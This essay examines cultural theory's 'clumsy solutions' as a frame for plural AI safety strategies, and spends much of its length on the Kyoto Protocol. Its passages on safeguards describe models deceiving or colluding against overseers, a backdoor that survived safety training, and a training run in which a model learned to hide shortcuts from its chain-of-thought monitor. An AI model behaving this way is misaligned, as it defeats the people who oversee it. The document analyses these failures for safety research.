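# Clumsy solutions and the case for plural AI safety strategies

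## What a clumsy solution is

A clumsy solution is a policy that deliberately combines rival definitions of the same problem, and their remedies, without first settling which definition is right. The idea comes from cultural theory, an account of social organization that the British anthropologist Mary Douglas began in the 1970s and that Aaron Wildavsky, Michael Thompson, Marco Verweij and others developed. Much of the evidence for it comes from environmental policy, especially on climate change and the management of rivers and lakes. In AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, people who disagree about what the problem is face a similar choice between settling on one strategy and combining several.

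Part of the field is technical work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the problem as ensuring that highly capable systems are "properly aligned with values", which leaves open whose values count. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two worldviews among them, one in which AI is a tool that people can control and one in which it is an agent that they cannot. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish three groups in the wider public debate, namely people who fear a catastrophe from very advanced AI, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who point to the harm it already does.

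Three kinds of organization do most AI safety work. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, train them to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Regulators write and enforce rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a move from high-level statements to laws and policies, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies. Civil society groups investigate, campaign and go to court, and some dispute how the problem is defined. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks), because highly capable models already need governing.

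### Wicked problems

Cultural theorists offer clumsiness as an answer to what Rittel and Webber (1973) called "wicked" problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail because science had developed around "tame" problems, such as finding mate in five moves in chess, where the task is fixed and anyone can check the answer. A wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed definition, no final test of success and no clear end point. Poverty is one of their examples. Someone who attributes it to a weak economy will propose a different policy from someone who attributes it to a lack of skills, so the choice of definition largely determines the remedy. A society with many values also has no undisputed public good by which to judge the result. Governments never finish with such problems and at best solve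 them repeatedly.

The textbook *AI Safety Book* classes AI safety as a wicked problem. It advises against treating the field as a mathematical puzzle with a permanent answer, and expects ongoing, coordinated work with strategies that change as circumstances do. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) applies the term to only some of AI's hard problems. It gives a city's water and sewer system as an example of a problem that is not wicked, since engineers know how to design a near-optimal one. Overcoming the scientific limits of today's AI systems is not wicked either, because there are accepted criteria for judging a proposed solution and researchers can try it out.

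Measurement can probably settle some disputes in AI safety but not others. Engineers can measure whether a monitoring program catches a model that hides its mistakes, and they should use whichever monitor works best. But no measurement can settle how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. The case for clumsy solutions applies to disputes of this second kind, and it has little to offer where a test exists.

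### Grid, group and the four ways of life

Thompson and Verweij (2004) argue in *The Case for Clumsiness* that a wicked problem can have only a few rival definitions. They propose that a small number of basic social forms combine into endless variety, much as a few kinds of particle make up all matter. This is a middle position between rational choice theory and post-structuralism. Rational choice theorists assume that everybody reasons alike, so reasoning cannot explain why one place has war and another peace. Post-structuralists treat every community as unique, which makes it hard to see how people ever understand one another across cultures.

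*Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (2016) lists several names for the theory: cultural theory, grid-group analysis, the theory of socio-cultural viability, neo-Durkheimian theory and plural rationality theory. In *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015), Verweij, Senior and colleagues write that many scholars now prefer "plural rationality theory", to avoid confusion with post-structuralist writing about culture.

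The basic forms come from two dimensions, grid and group. Grid is the extent to which prescribed roles constrain what a person may do. It is high where gender, descent, age or office determines who does what, and low where people compete or negotiate for their roles. Group is the extent to which membership of a bounded unit constrains thought and action. It is higher when members spend more time together and when the unit is harder to join. The extreme case is a monastery, whose members give up private property and depend on the community for everything. Where group is low, people choose their associates freely, but as a result they cannot count on anyone for help when they run into trouble.

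Each dimension is either high or low, giving four combinations. Each combination is a way of life, meaning a pattern of social relations and the beliefs that justify it. A ministry comes close to hierarchy, a protest camp to egalitarianism, and an open market to individualism. The fourth, fatalism, describes people who are bound by other people's rules but have no group to protect them. The table lists the beliefs that Thompson and Verweij attach to each way of life.

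| Way of life | Grid and group | Nature | Human nature | Fairness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High grid, high group | Stable within limits that experts can find | Flawed, but firm institutions can redeem it | By rank, or by need as experts judge it | Expert assessment and regulation |
| Egalitarianism | Low grid, high group | Fragile and interconnected | Caring, until markets and hierarchies corrupt it | Equality of result | Simpler living and strict precaution |
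| Individualism | Low grid, low group | Benign and resilient | Self-seeking | Those who put most in get most out | Trial and error in free markets |
| Fatalism | High grid, low group | Without rhyme or reason | Fickle and untrustworthy | Not to be had in this life | None: "why bother?" |

The remedies follow fairly directly from the beliefs about nature. If nature recovers from anything, mistakes do little lasting harm and people may as well experiment. If it is fragile, one mistake may do irreparable harm, so precaution is sensible. If it is stable up to a limit, somebody has to find and enforce that limit. Beliefs about other people have a similar effect, which Thompson and Verweij illustrate with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Over many rounds, players do better by trusting first and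 then responding in kind, which is how people behave in an individualistic setting. A fatalist has no reason to expect a second round and betrays at once. Because fatalists never build up trust or find a pattern in nature, they cannot learn, and doing nothing is a rational response.

High and low are matters of degree, so a critic can ask why there are exactly four types. Adding a middle value on each dimension would give nine. Thompson and Verweij concede that this is a reasonable objection. Their reply rests on a 1980 article by Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler, who redefined grid as how closed a social arrangement is and group as how strongly its members are connected, and then expressed the possible arrangements as a matrix of transactions. The matrix has only four solutions. But this result is about a formal model, and survey researchers have raised doubts about whether actual people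 fall into the four types.

The ways of life are also easy to misuse as labels for people. Verweij and colleagues stress that one person can follow different ways of life in different settings, and will eventually switch to another when events differ too much from what the old one led them to expect. According to the theory, the same mixture recurs at every scale, in households, firms and international bodies. Calling labs individualist, regulators hierarchical and campaigners egalitarian is therefore incomplete, since a lab that requires five signatures before releasing a model is, to that extent, a hierarchy.

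### Clumsy and elegant solutions

The law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" in a 1988 law review article on the selection of judges. According to Thompson and Verweij, Shapiro wanted to escape the idea that people facing contradictory definitions of a problem must choose one and reject the rest. They adopted his term, which came without a list of the definitions an institution should not reject, and took that list from their typology. The essence of clumsiness became "all the 'voices' heard, and responded to by the others". A later version of their paper, with seven more authors including Douglas and Steve Rayner, opened the book *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* (2006). Rayner gave a lecture the same year titled "Wicked Problems: Clumsy Solutions", from which Solving for Pattern's *clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013) quotes.

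A clumsy solution is a policy whose makers hear the adherents of every way of life, have them respond to one another, and combine their remedies. An elegant solution rests on one definition of the problem and leaves out the others. Elegance is attractive because a single definition gives a single measure of success. Thompson and Verweij nevertheless criticize many of the standard tools of policy analysis, including cost-benefit analysis and probabilistic risk assessment, and they name the World Trade Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as institutions that are not clumsy enough.

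Fourteen kinds of policy fall short of a clumsy solution because they leave out at least one of the four ways of life: four admit only one, six admit two and four admit three. Matthew Taylor, who then ran the RSA, a British charity for social reform, described all fourteen on its blog. He added, in the RSA's *just two more posts left in my series cultural theory for dummies* (2009), that including every view is not enough, and that the best conditions for a clumsy solution arise when the people who hold each view can engage creatively with the others.

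A clumsy solution does not depend on agreement about what the problem is. Thompson and Verweij expect that people who argue from different premises will never agree, and they think the conflict is useful. They describe three routes to a clumsy solution, each suited to one of the active ways of life. Egalitarians would have everyone deliberate as equals until they find a solution all can accept. Hierarchists would have officials and experts listen to the public, weigh the arguments and build the policy from above. Individualists would rely on checks and balances that force rivals to answer each other's criticisms, without any consensus. Thompson and Verweij think none of the three will succeed alone.

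Thompson and Verweij leave the place of fatalism unclear. They find only three stories in the climate debate because, they argue, a fatalist with a voice would no longer be a fatalist. But they later define clumsy institutions as those that exclude none of the voices, and their list includes the fatalist's "why bother?". They complicate this further in a note, where they write that hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism all need a little fatalism, while fatalism needs none of them and can sustain itself, as in a poverty trap. The simplest fix is to require the participation of the three active ways of life and treat fatalism as a condition that policymakers should watch for, perhaps by asking who has stopped turning up. This would change the rule from four voices to three, and nobody could then blame a policy's failure on the absence of fatalists.

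### Earlier uses of the theory on AI

As of December 2026, there appears to be no developed scholarly application of cultural theory to AI safety strategy. The closest works use the theory for other purposes. The earliest is a two-part article by the British social scientist Perri 6, who belongs to the neo-Durkheimian branch of cultural theory. *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001) deals with accountability and which decisions people should delegate to machines. *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2001) covers autonomy and liability. According to part II, the first part used neo-Durkheimian theory to explain the fears people project onto AI, and called the idea of an AI takeover a misplaced myth.

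Recent researchers have used cultural theory to describe opinions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from Douglas and Wildavsky's proposition that a person's worries about different hazards are related, and looks for groups of American adults whose views of AI are related to their views of dangerous driving. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory's four types to language models, splitting each type into eight sub-dimensions, such as obedience to authority or belief in fate, to compare the worldviews that different models express.

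Popular websites go further, with less support. The You On AI Field Guide's *Grid-Group Typology* classifies safety researchers who demand international coordination and regulatory oversight as hierarchists. On the same site, Orange Pill Wiki's *Cultural Theory of Risk* applies the clumsy thesis to AI, but only asserts that governance is more resilient when it includes all four perspectives than when one dominates. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, start from a different place but make the related complaint that a single "techno-utopian" approach dominates the study of existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's future), although most people do not share its values.

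Any account of a clumsy AI safety strategy is therefore largely a reconstruction. An elegant strategy might put all available effort into alignment research at the labs, on the view that the danger is a model with the wrong aims. A clumsy strategy would keep that research but also act on regulators' complaint that nobody checks the labs' results and campaigners' complaint that the people who bear the risk have no say. Each group would have to change how it works in response to the others. For example, inspectors might sit in on a lab's tests, and members of the public might help decide what the inspectors look for. Thompson and Verweij proposed nothing of the kind, and this example only illustrates the terms.

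### Four claims

Moving from the theory to such a proposal requires accepting four claims. Cultural theorists tend to make these claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

1. Framings are few. A framing is an account of what the problem is, who causes it and what would solve it. Support for this claim would come from surveys and studies of public debate in which people's positions cluster into a handful of types, preferably the ones the theory predicts.
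2. Each sees only part of the problem. Here the evidence would be facts that mattered to the outcome, that adherents of one framing missed and that adherents of another noticed.
3. Leaving one out makes policy fail. This takes more than a collection of failures with something missing. Researchers also have to look for elegant policies that succeeded.
4. Combining them works better. The evidence would be a comparison of clumsy and elegant policies on similar problems, by a standard of success that the researchers fixed beforehand.

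Even if people hold only four framings of AI risk, one of them might be correct and the others wrong. Thompson and Verweij come close to ruling this out when they write that science can neither prove nor falsify a policy story, though a note exempts stories that require water to flow uphill. That exemption could matter a good deal for AI, because whether developers can keep control of a much more capable system is at least partly a question of fact. Every framing might also be partial, but leave out too little to make a policy fail. And even if policies do fail when they leave out a framing, including every framing may not bring success, since the policy may end in deadlock or one measure may make another work less well. One elegant policy that worked would refute the third claim as it stands. The fourth claim is about what usually happens, so it could survive many exceptions.

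## The theoretical argument, and how a clumsy solution differs from a portfolio

Thompson and Verweij give three reasons for combining framings: each remedy covers only part of the problem, people whose framing is excluded will later obstruct the policy, and each way of life depends on the others to survive. All three describe what goes wrong when a framing is missing, and they give less support to the claim that combining framings works better.

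### Each remedy covers part of the problem

In the climate debate, Thompson and Verweij write, each side concentrates on the aspects of the problem that its own form of organization can remedy. Hierarchists see a lack of global planning, which experts and treaties could supply. Egalitarians see overconsumption in rich countries, which simpler living would cure. Individualists see an overreaction, and expect cheaper technology to deal with whatever part of the problem is real. A policy based on one or two of these accounts will therefore address only one or two aspects of climate change.

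A partial response may still be enough. Suppose a town has lead in its drinking water and holds too few public meetings about the water supply. Replacing the pipes will stop the poisoning whether or not the town holds more meetings. How much a policy loses by leaving out a framing depends on how much of the harm the framing explains, and the theory gives no way to estimate this. Thompson and Verweij are themselves cautious, and call a narrow policy "at best, partial and, at worst, irrelevant".

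The mechanism also creates a difficulty for the theory. If people notice only the aspects of a problem that they know how to remedy, nobody will notice an aspect for which no way of life has a remedy, and hearing every voice would not reveal it.

Remedies can also conflict. If one person wants developers to prove that a product is harmless before they sell it, and another wants them to sell it and see what happens, developers cannot do both with the same product. A compromise might apply one rule to some products and the other rule to the rest, but each remedy would then cover fewer products than it would alone, a loss that the argument about coverage leaves out.

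### Excluded groups obstruct policy later

Thompson and Verweij argue that in a democracy, a policy loses legitimacy when its makers ignore a political voice, and that the people they ignored eventually force their way into the debate. Their examples include the protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and the riots at the G8 summit in Genoa. They expect this to lead to deadlock, or to a loss of public trust that spreads beyond the policy.

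The protests in Seattle and Genoa are good evidence that excluded people can disrupt a meeting, but weaker evidence that they can defeat a policy. Showing that would require following the policy for some years afterwards. Obstruction also takes resources, such as votes, money, lawyers or skills that the other side needs. So this argument gives policymakers a reason to include groups roughly in proportion to the trouble they can cause, and no reason to include people who can cause none, a group that includes fatalists more or less by definition. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the excluded group is right, since a government could prevent obstruction by compensating its opponents without changing its view of the problem.

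In *Clumsy solutions for a complex world*, Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006) give a version of the argument that avoids some of these objections. They point out that each perspective expresses how a significant part of the population thinks people should live with one another and with nature. If that is a reason to listen to each perspective, it applies even when the people who hold it have no power to obstruct anything. But it is a moral reason, and someone can accept it without expecting better results.

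Thompson and Verweij accept that including everybody can also end in deadlock, and expect it wherever all three active positions are present but sharply polarized. In their view, productive and unproductive arguments differ in the quality of communication. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers judge the quality of communication only after they know how a policy turned out, they can attribute any deadlock to poor communication.

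### Each way of life depends on the others

The most ambitious argument is that any way of life would eventually undermine itself if left alone. Egalitarians have no leaders and take no votes, so they can settle a disagreement only by talking until everyone agrees or by expelling the dissenters. They also rule out the competition that much economic activity depends on, so they stay poor. Hierarchists can settle quarrels in many ways, such as promoting one of the parties or redrawing their responsibilities, but they are prone to corruption and tunnel vision without outsiders who distrust them and demand openness. Individualists need others to enforce contracts and to protest when a few winners become too rich for anyone to compete with. Even fatalists have a function in this scheme, because hierarchies rely on their resignation and their condition gives egalitarians a source of moral outrage.

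Much of this is plausible as a description of whole societies, but the claim that each policy needs every way of life goes further. A furniture maker needs courts to enforce its contracts, but it does not need judges to help design the chairs. Cultural theorists can reply that the same four patterns recur at every scale, so a single policy has the same needs as a society. If so, no policy that leaves out a way of life should last long, and a few long-lasting exceptions would be enough to refute this prediction.

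The theory also has a weaker version. Selle (1991), a friendly critic, reports in *Culture and the Study of Politics* that Wildavsky and his co-authors assumed only that a stable form of organization needs at least two ways of life. For example, hierarchy and egalitarianism together produce social democracy, and individualism and fatalism together produce authoritarianism. If two are enough for stability, the argument from dependence cannot show that a policy needs three or four.

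Selle also complains that the definition of grid shifts. He cites Douglas and Wildavsky's comparison of two American anti-nuclear groups. The Clamshell Alliance had strict rules for making decisions and for stopping leaders from taking control, while the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power was much less formal. Grid is supposed to measure rules, so the Alliance should have scored higher, but Douglas and Wildavsky placed it lower. A defender could say that only rules assigning people to roles should count, which would make sense of the placement. Still, analysts have to settle the definition before looking at a case. Otherwise they can probably find some trace of every way of life in any institution that has survived.

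The argument from dependence is functionalist, meaning that it explains social arrangements by what they do for one another. In a review of *Cultural Theory*, the 1990 book by Thompson, Richard Ellis and Wildavsky, Fjellman (1992) describes the ways of life as competitors in "a kind of systemic codependency". Verweij (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Constrained Relativism*, admits that the theory has a functionalist streak, and reconciles this with permanent conflict by assuming that most social situations contain several rival groups, each trying to impose its own way of organizing on the rest. This assumption explains why the conflict never ends, but not why the ways of life should get what they need from one another. Individualists, for example, may depend on inspectors while campaigning successfully to abolish them.

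How much these objections matter depends on what a policymaker wants from the theory. *Grid-group cultural theory* (Mamadouh, 1999) distinguishes people who treat the theory as a heuristic from those who treat it as a full explanation of social life. The argument about coverage requires only a heuristic. A policymaker could use the four ways of life as a checklist and learn something, even if the types are imperfect and there should be five. The argument from dependence, the hardest of the three to defend, requires the full theory.

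### What a portfolio leaves out

A portfolio spreads effort over several strategies that need not take any account of one another. For example, a foundation that accepts the argument about coverage might divide its money equally between alignment research, work on regulation and public campaigns, without ever putting the recipients in contact. That would not be a clumsy solution, which requires the supporters of each strategy to respond to the others.

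Thompson and Verweij place clumsiness between two kinds of failure, a monologue and a "shouting match amongst the totally deaf". A portfolio avoids the monologue but does nothing to make the parties listen to each other. In *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, Ney and Verweij (2015) state that clumsy solutions emerge from problem-solving through dialogue. They trace the approach to Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's "post-normal science", a way of doing research when facts are uncertain, people disagree about values and a decision cannot wait.

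A portfolio also doesn't have to include rival definitions of the problem. A lab that applies seven alignment techniques to the same model has a portfolio, but all seven may assume that the danger is a model with the wrong aims. The lab's strategy would then still be elegant in the theory's terms.

For these reasons, evidence for clumsy solutions is not automatically evidence for portfolios, or vice versa. A case study might describe a policy that worked after officials, companies and campaigners had argued for ten years and all changed their positions. The success might be due to the variety of measures, the changes of position, or both. A researcher who wanted to credit variety alone would need a similar case in which the same three groups had worked separately. Similarly, investors who own many different shares are less exposed to the collapse of one company, but this gives companies no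 reason to consult one another about their plans.

### Safeguards that fail together

The usual argument for a portfolio is that some part of it will probably work, an idea engineers call defense in depth. If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time, their failures are independent, and any one of them is enough to prevent an accident, then all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Three mediocre safeguards can therefore be much more reliable together than a single good one.

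This result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose a common cause, such as a false assumption behind all three designs, defeats them all 10% of the time, and each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall. When the common cause is absent, each safeguard then fails at a rate *q*, where 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* is about 11.1%. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. That is more than twelve times the earlier figure, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would hardly help, because the chance that they all fail can't drop below 10%. Even a common cause with a 1% chance would roughly double the original figure, to 1.7%.

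Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment. They compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the figure stays at 10%, which is ten times worse than the single technique. Dung and Mai then ask which of these situations alignment research is closer to, a question that they believe nobody had studied directly. They took seven techniques and judged whether each was prone to seven general failure modes, meaning conditions in which it has a real chance of failing:

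- High cost: the technique makes systems more expensive or less capable, so developers may not use it. Researchers call this cost a "safety tax".
- Capability jump: AI abilities become extreme, or advance very suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to share human aims early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the people or programs that oversee them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on many unrelated tasks.
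- Hard checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Prone to |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Everything except high cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by a set of written principles | Everything except high cost |
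| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | Everything except high cost |
| AI debate | Two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | Everything except early deception; high cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Early deception and bad generalization |
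| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High cost; capability jump and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the result | High cost and bad generalization |

The three cheapest techniques, the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' common origin. All three adjust a model in much the same way after its initial training and assume that checking work is easier than doing it. A lab that used all three might therefore get little more protection than it would from one. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which three standard techniques failed to remove a hidden "backdoor" that made a model misbehave only when a certain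 trigger appeared in its prompt.

Techniques with different weaknesses tend to be expensive or hard to combine. Debate and representation engineering would together cover everything except bad generalization, but it is unclear whether they are compatible. Debate and iterated amplification both assume that a model learns its abilities and aims in the same process, whereas labs usually train abilities first and adjust behavior later. Scientist AI may need a new architecture. Dung and Mai add that labs could hold some techniques in reserve and switch to them if conditions change, which would make a portfolio useful even if its techniques cannot be combined.

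The table records two researchers' judgments, which they describe as exploratory and highly uncertain. It shows shared failure modes, not measured correlations, and two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but rarely succumb to the same instance of it. Some of the judgments are also unstable. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the researchers concede in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. The finding about the techniques that need few resources looks more reliable, because it follows from how they work.

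The analysis's narrow scope is its main limitation for the wider question of plural strategies. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety tests and governance, and suggest only that these differ enough from training methods to be promising extra layers. Before relying on both a regulator's inspection and a lab's training, someone would want to know whether they fail in the same circumstances. For instance, an inspector who depends on the lab's own test results will miss whatever those tests miss.

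Dung and Mai's discussion of cost does give a reason to involve institutions other than labs. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with the cheap techniques, but a company that adopted them could fall behind its competitors. Dung and Mai therefore suggest public funding for these techniques, and political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety. This government support would add to the portfolio and also change which techniques the labs can afford to use.

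### Safeguards that interfere

A new safeguard can also make the existing ones worse. The three independent safeguards that each fail 20% of the time have a 0.8% chance of all failing together. Adding a fourth that fails half the time cuts the chance of joint failure to 0.4% if it doesn't affect the others. But if it raises their failure rate to 30%, perhaps because the staff who run them become complacent, the chance is 0.3³ × 0.5, or 1.35%. The break-even point is about 25%, so even fairly mild interference can make joint failure more likely than it was without the fourth safeguard.

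Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a real case of interference at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of misbehavior. The penalty therefore gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts as well as to stop taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

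Someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end, while seeing what looked like an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

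Both safeguards belonged to one company, whose staff presumably agreed about what they were trying to prevent. The case is therefore good evidence that people who design one safeguard should know about the others. But a careful engineer with no interest in cultural theory could have found the mistake, so the case is not evidence that designers also need to hear from people who frame the problem differently.

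Interference in one place can also become a common cause of failure elsewhere. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes similar accidents at a competing lab ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It warns that later models could partly inherit the effects of this training if developers start their training from the reasoning of affected models. It adds that the immediate harm is limited because Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report. But two competitors had made the same kind of error, so a second lab with similar methods provides little backup.

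The clearest advantage of a clumsy solution over a portfolio is that people who have to answer one another are more likely to discover when one measure interferes with another. But they may also become less independent. After years of meetings, a regulator may come to share a lab's assumptions, and a campaign group may stop asking about things that the regulator and the lab regard as settled. Suppose dialogue removes the interference in the four-safeguard example, reducing joint failure from 1.35% to 0.4%. If the same dialogue gives all four safeguards a shared blind spot that defeats them 1% of the time, joint failure returns to about 1.35%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI safety.

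### When one failure is enough

These calculations assume that one working safeguard prevents the accident. For some problems, though, one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If five labs each build a system that could cause one, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it safe, the probability that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A sixth lab with the same chance would lower this to 53%. To raise the probability for five labs to 90%, each would need about a 97.9% chance of keeping its system safe, which means cutting its failure rate by almost four fifths.

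Correlation has the opposite effect among labs. If their failures all have the same cause, so that the labs are either all safe or all unsafe, the chance that every lab is safe rises from 59% to 90%. Diverse safeguards help inside a lab because they fail at different times, but diversity among labs creates more separate occasions for something to go wrong. The case for variety inside a lab therefore does not carry over to the industry, where a minimum standard for every lab may be worth more than five different approaches.

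Real AI safety strategies contain both structures. If each of the five labs has three independent safeguards that each fail 20% of the time, then each lab is 99.2% safe, and all five are safe 96% of the time. If each lab also has a 10% chance, independent of the other labs, that a common cause defeats all three of its safeguards, the chance that all five are safe falls back to 59%.

The argument about coverage is hard to combine with the arithmetic of backups. If each remedy deals with a different part of the problem, none can replace another. Three remedies that each work 80% of the time will all work only 51% of the time, and if any of them fails, its part of the problem remains unsolved. A supporter of clumsy solutions who relies on this argument cannot also claim the 0.8% figure, which applies to safeguards that each cover the whole problem.

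People who hold different framings will also disagree about which calculation applies. Someone who shares the individualists' belief that the world recovers from most mistakes will see five labs as five chances to discover a good method, while someone who believes a single mistake may be irreparable will see five chances of disaster. A clumsy compromise between them is sensible for many risks. But if people could not recover from a serious AI accident, a compromise that let some labs proceed by trial and error would leave the fatal risk in place.

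## Climate policy: the predictions and the record

Cultural theorists have applied their ideas to climate change since 1989, when the British anthropologist Steve Rayner accused his colleagues of "fiddling while the world warms". *Clumsy solutions and climate change* (Verweij, 2022) sorts the resulting work into seven predictions and concludes that they "have stood the test of time". Most of them turned out roughly right, but many economists and policy analysts who didn't use cultural theory made similar predictions in the same years. Thompson and Verweij also declared the Kyoto Protocol dead in 2004, a few months before Russia's ratification allowed it to take effect.

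### Three stories about the climate

Thompson and Verweij describe the climate debate as a contest between three stories. Each story starts from the beliefs about nature that go with one way of life, and has a villain, heroes and a moral.

Egalitarians tell a story of profligacy. The villain is an unequal industrial society whose pursuit of profit makes people want things they don't need, such as bottled water and fast cars. The same logic supposedly produces pollution, racism and misogyny, so tackling one means tackling them all. Egalitarians want rich countries to cut their emissions drastically, stop any activity that nobody has proved harmless, and hand decisions down to the grassroots. The heroes are protest groups such as Earth First!, a radical environmental movement without formal leaders.

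Hierarchists blame a lack of global planning. They argue that any single household, firm or country contributes so little to warming that it has no reason to cut its emissions alone, and that the consequences are too distant in space and time for most people to consider. Their villains are governments that resist expert advice and binding treaties, chiefly the United States and Australia in 2004. They want all governments to agree on who will cut emissions, by how much and when, and then to impose the agreement at home.

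Individualists think the alarm over climate change is overblown, and they blame it on naive idealists and international officials who want bigger budgets. Groups such as the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, doubted that people were warming the planet or that warming would be a catastrophe, and thought the money spent on fighting it might do more good elsewhere. They also pointed out that wind and solar power were quickly getting cheaper. They wanted to leave the matter to inventors and entrepreneurs.

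### Why cultural theorists expected Kyoto to fail

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 came closest to the hierarchists' remedy. It set binding targets for 38 industrialized countries, which together were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 5.2% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. A country could meet part of its target by buying permits from another country, or by paying for reductions in a developing country through the Clean Development Mechanism. Developing countries had no targets.

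Verweij (2001), in *A snowball against global warming*, called Kyoto's form of cooperation "doomed to fail". Talks in The Hague had just broken down, but Verweij thought even complete success there would have made no difference to the climate. The 2004 paper with Thompson explains why. Kyoto's designers assumed that preventing climate change was an expensive public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, and that only a binding treaty between all governments could provide it. Governments rarely ratify and carry out costly global treaties, because their ideologies and financial interests differ too much. Such a treaty also divides up the cost without lowering it, whereas cheaper technology would lower it.

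Prins and Rayner (2007), in *The Wrong Trousers*, added that the negotiators had copied the wrong models. Treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons had dealt with tame problems, whereas climate change is a wicked one. *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same complaint about the ozone treaties without using cultural theory. Prins and Rayner also objected to creating a market by government decree, which they thought invited abuse. Their main example was the burning of a waste gas from chemical plants, which accounted for two thirds of all payments under the Clean Development Mechanism up to 2012. They also argued that the focus on emissions had made adaptation, or preparing for a changed climate, almost taboo. In 1992 Al Gore had called adaptation "a kind of laziness".

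### Entry into force and effect on emissions

Thompson and Verweij's 2004 paper refers to "the recent implosion of the Kyoto Protocol". To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. By March 2003, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), 105 countries had ratified, but they accounted for only 43.9% of those emissions. The United States had refused, so the treaty needed Russia, whose 17.9% would bring the total to 61.8%. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Russia Isn’t Bluffing on Kyoto* reported that an adviser to President Putin announced that December that Russia would not ratify the treaty "in its present form". Thompson and Verweij concluded that a decade of effort had finally collapsed.

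They published the paper in June 2004. By then Putin had promised to speed up ratification, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005.

Other observers made the same mistake. *Practical Climate Change Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also judged that Russia "probably will not" ratify. In *The Lessons of Kyoto*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, the writer admits assuming, like many others, that the treaty was already dead when President George W. Bush rejected it. But the error matters more for cultural theory, because Thompson and Verweij used the treaty's supposed collapse to illustrate why no single perspective can be put into practice alone. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a study of how countries bargained over the treaty, better explains its survival.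 European countries rewarded others for ratifying, for instance with progress towards EU membership. Governments that trade favors don't need to agree about the climate, and cultural theory barely addresses such bargains.

Verweij revised the argument for the 2006 book on clumsy solutions. *Is the Kyoto Protocol Merely Irrelevant, or Positively Harmful* (Verweij 2006) begins with Russia's change of mind, and its title shifts the dispute from whether the treaty would exist to whether it would do any good. Verweij had already argued in 2001 that the treaty would do nothing for the climate, so this was not simply a retreat. But when the treaty took effect in 2005, it disproved the claim about ratification without settling the claim about emissions, which needed different evidence.

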